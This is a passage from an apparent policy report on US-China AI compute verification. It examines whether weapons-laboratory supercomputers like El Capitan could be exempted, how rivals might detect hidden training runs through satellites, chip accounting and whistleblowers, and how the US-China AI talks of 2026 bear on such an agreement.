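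The lower the agreement set the limit, the more it would restrict the laboratory's work. Some scientists train small models while a simulation is running and use them to speed up its next steps, which they couldn't easily do on a separate machine. A limit of 10^22 FLOP might rule out the larger of these models, while 10^25 FLOP is probably enough for most models of a single physical process. The inspector would then have to check that many small runs weren't parts of one large run.

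The separate AI machine would often be classified too, since Los Alamos wants to train models on secret data from weapons tests. But inspectors would no longer have to check simulation programs there, and could use methods researchers designed for AI. For example, a sealed system could repeat part of a training run and report only the run's size and whether it matched the declaration.

El Capitan would still need monitoring to confirm that nobody was training large models on it. Before asking for access to classified machines, the United States and China could test the sensors on unclassified ones such as Tuolumne. The host country's scientists would hide training runs among realistic simulations, and the other country's inspectors would try to find the training runs. The tests would show how often the sensors failed on real simulation programs and thousands of chips, which the 2026 experiments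 could not.

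## How could a rival detect banned AI work on an uninspected government machine?

A rival would have a fair chance of finding a large secret computer, but little chance of learning from outside whether a known one was training a banned model. Satellites or purchasing records may reveal the cooling, electricity and thousands of chips that a big machine needs, but its work leaves far fewer traces. China already knows where El Capitan is, so it would only have to find out what the machine was doing. The United States would also have to find the computers of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, about which outsiders know almost nothing.

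### Cooling and electricity

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and large machines need bulky equipment to remove it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the computers could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building would stand out.

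Smaller sites look much more ordinary. The training times in the table assume that the chips run at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those at hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 290 days |
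| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small units outside a 12-metre container | 290 days | 8 years |

Satellites would be a good safeguard if an agreement banned only runs above 10^27 FLOP, because a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about eight years to reach that limit. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach it in a month, so satellites would be a poor safeguard.

The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four sites are a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones. The conversion from megawatts to chips will also go out of date as chips become more efficient. El Capitan has about 44,000 H100-equivalents and uses 30 megawatts, so a 10-megawatt site with equally efficient chips would hold about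 15,000.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state might also hide the cooling by building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water. But concealment brings in more people who could talk. For example, Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have built underwater data centres, so a state that hired one would create a new group of possible informants.

Electricity records could narrow the search, since a data centre draws steady power day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has at least 137 such mines, averaging about 75 megawatts each. The rival would also need to get the records from the other state's utilities, and a secret site could generate its own power. Harack and colleagues leave it to future research whether a state could prove that its grid supplies no hidden data centres without revealing the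 grid's layout.

### Counting chips

A rival could also count the chips that manufacturers have sold and look for any that are missing. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its data to their owners. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million belonging to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That number would set only a very loose limit on the size of a hidden machine, since a million H100s would have more than 20 times El Capitan's capacity.

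Researchers have located the facilities for only 15 per cent of total AI computing power, and this figure is probably not very informative about China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives the same percentage for 13 large sites, all in the United States, which held about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. Coverage has since widened, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, updated on 23 November 2026, lists a report from that month on Huawei's Horinger data centre in China.

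These counts also depend heavily on what owners disclose. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers find sites through sources such as company announcements, news reports and social media, then study them using satellite images and permits. A weapons laboratory would avoid announcing a secret machine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that images provide an independent check on company publications and permits. That check is most useful once an analyst knows where to look.

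Ownership data can also mislead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them. If Amazon owns the hardware behind NNSA's classified cloud, a count like this would list those chips as Amazon's, even though they are used for weapons work.

Procurement records could provide some of the missing evidence. Chinese military units have published tenders for computing, and a large machine also needs transformers, chillers and network equipment. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag large purchases of AI hardware and that governments compare those purchases with customs data. A state could evade these checks by buying through shell companies or making the chips itself.

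### Why domestic chips are harder to track

Supply accounting is a subtraction:

possible hidden capacity = total supply − capacity at verified sites

The result is only as accurate as the figure for total supply. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* uses data on chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. It doesn't cover the processors in China's Sunway machines, such as OceanLight. A Chinese organisation designed those processors and SMIC made them in China, so no foreign manufacturer or customs office has a record of them.

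Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is currently infeasible. China wouldn't need one to make more Sunway processors, because it could make them at a known factory and leave some out of its reports. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that secret production would make chip accounting misleading. They add that money and skilled workers committed to known production aren't available for secret production, which allows a rough estimate of how much a state could be hiding. Inspectors could get a better figure by visiting the factories, if the agreement covered this type of processor.

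A hidden machine built from slower chips would need more of them to match the same computing power. Matching 10,000 H100s would take about 180,000 of OceanLight's processors, or around 175 cabinets if each held 1,024. A machine that escaped the chip count would therefore need a larger building and probably more cooling, so a rival's satellites would have a better chance of finding it.

### Finding out what a known machine is doing

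Satellite images could show China that El Capitan was running, but not whether it was simulating a warhead or training a language model. Intercepting communications would help little. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the network inside the data centre, and El Capitan does classified work on a network closed to outsiders.

A rival could ask whether a machine was suspiciously large for its stated purpose. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to use $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations. This test would work badly at Livermore, because no machine is obviously too big for weapons simulation.

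A rival would then have to rely on spies and hackers. Baker and colleagues treat national intelligence as a separate layer of verification and point out that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. But the IAEA can follow up a tip by asking to visit the site. If American intelligence heard about a banned run on an exempt Chinese machine, no inspector could check. The United States would have to make the accusation without an inspector's findings, and publishing its own evidence might expose the source. Harack and colleagues add that even great powers can't count on being able to keep observing each other's computing, because security practices change.

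A rival might also detect a banned model from a sudden jump in its owner's abilities. China, for example, might notice that American laboratories were designing weapons unusually quickly. Baker and colleagues warn that such signs may appear only after the model has caused harm or given its owner an advantage, especially if the owner uses it internally for research. They also doubt that outsiders could quickly distinguish the effects of banned AI from those of permitted AI or ordinary progress. Even with Aires Tide, whose results NNSA published, outsiders can't tell how much the AI contributed.

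### Would staff report a violation?

Baker and colleagues also count whistleblower programmes as a layer of verification, because large AI projects involve many people. They found 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. The people who run the computers and the officials who approve the work might also notice a violation.

Under one proposal, a state would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building secured by the other party. Employees would read the parts of the state's declaration that concerned their own work and could report anything false. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had made a report. Even someone who had never heard of a banned AI run might expose it, for instance by noticing that the declaration listed twice as much computing time for their simulation as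 it had used.

Rewards can encourage people to come forward. Wasil and colleagues describe how three whistleblowers revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day in customer funds. The bank paid $415 million to settle the case, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. American law protected them, but an employee who revealed nuclear secrets to China would risk prison.

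Harack and colleagues conclude that whistleblowing can help in open settings such as academic research, but they assume it won't help with militaries or secret government projects. The state could keep the banned work away from anyone in the whistleblowing programme, choose loyal staff, or threaten employees' families, and the other party would have no reliable way to rule this out. Limiting each employee to a yes-or-no answer would protect secrets, but a frightened employee could still lie.

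For a weapons laboratory, Harack and colleagues have the stronger argument. Baker and colleagues concede that a state might confine a violation to a small, carefully vetted group, and weapons laboratories already vet their staff and restrict who knows what. The contributor counts come from companies building major products from scratch, and further training of an existing model might need far fewer people. Baker and colleagues expect that number to fall further as AI takes over engineering work.

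A large run is harder to hide on a shared machine. A run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy all of El Capitan for nearly a week, and scientists at three laboratories would notice that their jobs had stopped. But if the laboratory spread the same run over a year, it would use less than 2 per cent of the machine, and hardly anyone would have reason to ask questions.

### How an exemption hides work elsewhere

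An exempt machine can also make it harder to detect violations at other sites. Suppose the United States knew that China had obtained 100,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors had found 70,000. If China had to declare all its chips, the missing 30,000 would be strong evidence of a violation. If its weapons laboratory were exempt, China could say the missing chips were there, even if they were in a secret data centre. A cap on the size of the exempt machine would limit how many missing chips China could explain this way.

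The same excuse would cover other evidence. A new cooling plant or power line at the laboratory would no longer be suspicious, because the laboratory could legally expand its computers. If leading AI researchers stopped publishing, China could say they had taken classified jobs, and inspectors would have no right to interview them.

Inspectors would also have to keep searching for hidden machines for as long as the agreement lasts. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to find hidden machines only once, at the start of the agreement. That no longer holds if an exempt laboratory can pass new chips to a hidden site.

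Harack and colleagues explain why several independent checks are normally better than one. If a cheat has a 20 per cent chance of evading one check and a 5 per cent chance of evading another, the chance of evading both is:

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1 per cent

This holds only if the checks fail independently. A state with an exemption could give the same explanation for missing chips, unusual power use and absent researchers, so the checks could all fail together.

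Monitoring the laboratory's entrances would restore some of the lost information. Inspectors could record the serial numbers of chips going in and out without seeing the machine or its programs. China could not then claim that missing chips were inside unless inspectors had recorded them entering. But the United States would also learn how large the machine was, which an exemption might have been meant to conceal.

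## Would the United States and China agree to include their own government machines?

Neither government appears to have said publicly whether it would include its own machines. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions. The AI passages in their September summit statements don't mention computing hardware, inspections or weapons laboratories. Both governments have strong reasons to keep classified machines out of an agreement. They might more easily agree to warn each other of very large training runs, which for now could work without opening the laboratories.

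### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China began official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a Sandia study, describes the results of the talks as modest and this agreement as the most significant.

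Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, they formally established the dialogue and agreed to create the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

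In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

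The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

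The Shenzhen understanding concerns who decides to launch a military operation. Livermore could train a model of any size on El Capitan without violating the understanding, and a list of El Capitan's chips wouldn't help China check whether the United States was complying. An earlier American-led declaration on military AI, which 55 countries had endorsed by the time of the Sandia study, also covers how armed forces use the technology, not the computers that produce it.

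The silence of the United States and China is weak evidence that they would refuse to include their machines. A government doesn't need to ask for an exemption until someone proposes a rule that would cover its machines, and neither government has proposed one.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

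- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement doesn't mention compute declarations, military AI or government computers. It places duties on developers, and the only developers it names are companies. But Los Alamos wants to train its own large models on data from weapons tests, which would make the laboratory a developer too. The parties would then have to decide whether independent experts could examine those models.

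*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. Britain also has its own interest in this question, because its IAEA agreement has a national security exclusion and its negotiators would probably want one for computers too.

### The developers' request of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development carried out by AI itself, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, so it would benefit if the government agreed.

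Amodo says such tools might check, for example, an operator's claim that its chips are only running finished models, that the model in use is one that passed certain tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo is building a pilot system with network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing other methods on servers with H100s, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat those methods.

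Livermore would have to prove a different claim from these, that El Capitan had run no large training job among its secret simulations. Amodo writes that it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims matter most, so the US government could ask for work on this one. The political risk would be small, since paying for a test on unclassified programs wouldn't commit the government to opening a laboratory.

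American companies that accepted monitors in their own data centres would also have reason to object to an exemption for government machines if it let a government laboratory train similar models without monitors.

### A view from inside a weapons laboratory

In the April 2025 Sandia study, Camp and Bachman recommended a meeting between the two leaders with AI at the top of the agenda, as well as official talks on military AI. The first recommendation has been partly met, since Trump and Xi discussed AI at all three of their meetings in 2026, though alongside trade and Iran.

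Camp and Bachman also recommended informal talks that include more scientists and technical experts. They wanted the national laboratories to play a key role, and named Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center. Their executive summary presents the laboratories as organisers of talks and sources of expertise, and doesn't discuss whether foreign inspectors might want to see the laboratories' own computers.

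This role makes sense because people who guard weapons secrets know what an inspection could expose. It also creates a conflict of interest, because Sandia's researchers share El Capitan and Venado with the other two laboratories and would be advising on rules that might restrict their own work. If they concluded that nobody could safely inspect a classified machine, other countries would want a second opinion.

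According to the study, American and Chinese policy statements also differ on the role of the United Nations and similar bodies in setting and overseeing AI rules, which makes it harder to decide who would receive a declaration. In early 2025 the Trump administration seemed to be moving away from multilateral approaches. That favours a direct exchange of declarations between Washington and Beijing over a global register, and is a bad sign for the Manchester Compact.

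### What each side would risk

The United States would risk exposing weapons secrets if it included its government machines, and American law already bars officials from giving Restricted Data to inspectors under the nuclear agreements. The United States also fears losing AI models. In spring 2026, the White House accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The weapons laboratories run a commercial frontier model on classified computers, so a Chinese inspector there would be close to both the weapons secrets and the model.

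American officials also think the United States is winning. Bessent said that China was probably many years behind in chips, and that NVIDIA's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He was defending the export controls, so his estimate is partisan. But a government that believes it is winning has little reason to accept a limit on its own machines. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

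China probably keeps its fastest machines secret partly because it fears sanctions, and a declaration could expose it to more of them. American officials could use a register of China's chips to work out which companies made them, estimate how many chips China's factories can produce, and choose the next targets for sanctions.

China might therefore demand that the United States promise not to use declarations to enforce export controls. The United States could make that promise, but China would struggle to check whether it was kept. If the United States sanctioned a chip supplier a year later, it could say that the information had come from a spy or a customs record.

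*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) proposes a partial remedy called filterability. Monitoring equipment would separate information about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state could check what the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. Daley acknowledges that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state, and that no safeguard of this kind can control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

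### Does the leader gain anything from monitoring?

A large enough lead in AI might give the state that holds it a lasting and decisive advantage. If so, requiring the United States to tell China about each large training run in advance would give China more time to catch up. Such a rule would favor the state that was behind at the leader's expense. Bessent's statements suggest that the administration takes the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that he warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

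Daley describes when advance notice could still benefit both states. Each would have to expect the other to keep developing AI, doubt that a small lead would last, and think that a surprise could harm it more than secrecy would help it. For example, if China discovered an enormous unexplained training run, it might rush out a poorly tested rival model, which the United States would then have to deal with. Advance notice could prevent that rush without stopping either country's work.

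Daley assumes that these conditions hold and doesn't try to prove it. The incident channel is modest evidence in his favour, because it shows that both governments see some value in warning each other. But the leader gives up much less by reporting an accident than by announcing its next model.

A warning agreement would be easier to combine with secret laboratory machines than a strict ban would. If the parties had to announce only training runs above 10^27 FLOP, El Capitan would take about 22 months to reach the threshold. A laboratory that wanted a frontier model sooner would have to get it from a company, and China would already have been notified of the company's run. China would not learn about any further training on weapons data, which might take a tiny fraction of the computation. Future laboratory machines would also give China less reassurance, because they would be faster and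 reach the threshold sooner.

Daley insists that notice must come early. If monitors find a run only after someone has finished and copied the model, the other state learns of it too late to prevent it.

### The 1963 precedent

Daley's history of the nuclear test ban suggests that negotiators might leave the laboratories out if they can't agree on inspections. Seismic instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites, where they might also have spied. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two governments failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

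The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground. The United States and China might similarly cover commercial data centres and leave out weapons laboratories. The comparison is limited because testing underground still kept explosions out of the atmosphere, whereas a state could move a banned training run from a commercial data centre to an uncovered laboratory and get the same model.

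Domestic opponents could exploit this gap. Daley warns that uncertainty about cheating leads politicians to demand more intrusive inspection, which raises fears of spying and makes states restrict access further. A US senator could sincerely argue that no agreement is verifiable while China's weapons laboratory is exempt and also oppose any treaty that opened Livermore to inspection, which together would rule out every agreement.

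### After New START

New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, which suggests little willingness to allow inspections of strategic weapons, though it is weaker evidence about China, which was never a party. The United States wants China included in any successor treaty, so AI computers and warheads could end up in the same negotiation. That would give each side more to trade, but a dispute over warheads could also hold up an agreement on computers.

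The loss of expertise may matter more over time. New START gave American and Russian officials a reason to keep trained inspectors and rehearse visits to secret bases. Without inspections, those skills will probably fade. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. The group worked within an established system of arms control, while an AI equivalent would have to work much faster and with less of that system left.

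Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a proposal to reverse the usual exemption. States would monitor only the computing used for military AI, much as inspectors now track nuclear material. This would cover the most concerning machines and spare ordinary companies. But it would apply to the computers that both governments most want to protect, and a state could avoid monitoring by calling its military work civilian.

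### Would the same exemption be fair to both?

The two countries' known holdings are unequal, but the comparison depends on how negotiators define the exemption. The table uses public figures. It counts El Capitan and Venado for the United States. For China, it counts LineShine, OceanLight and the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer under definitions that would let China include them.

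| Exemption | United States (H100-equivalents) | China (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratories' own classified machines | About 47,000, and more once Mission opens | Unknown |
| Any state machine that does some weapons work | About 47,000 | Up to 38,000 in known machines, plus any secret ones |
| The same fixed cap for each country | 47,000, if set at the current American level | 47,000, if China chose to build that much |
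| 0.5 per cent of each country's AI computing | About 53,000 | About 5,600 |

The last row is very rough. For the United States, it uses the 71 per cent of world capacity that five American cloud companies control. For China, it uses the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to the country without naming an owner, and it assumes that each matches an H100. China's real total could be quite different. Even so, China would be unlikely to accept a percentage rule that allowed the United States several times as much secret computing.

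Exempting government machines without a size limit would favour whichever country could build faster. That is probably the United States at present, because it can buy the best chips freely while restricting China's purchases. Giving both countries the same fixed cap on exempt computing power would be fairer, and New START set a precedent by giving Russia and the United States the same limit on deployed warheads. A cap at the current American level would still favour the United States at first, because China might need years to reach it.

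An exemption would be unsafe even if it applied equally to both countries. Under a ban on runs above 10^25 FLOP, El Capitan could break the limit in a week, and the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer could do so in two. The larger American machine would give the United States a lead of only days, which would do little to reassure either government.

The gap in public information is harder to fix. El Capitan's location and approximate size are public, but those of the computers at China's weapons laboratory are not. If both countries excluded their weapons laboratories, China would give up little by keeping its laboratory's machines secret, but the United States would lose its right to ask about them. American negotiators could reasonably demand that each side at least state the size of the machines it was withholding.
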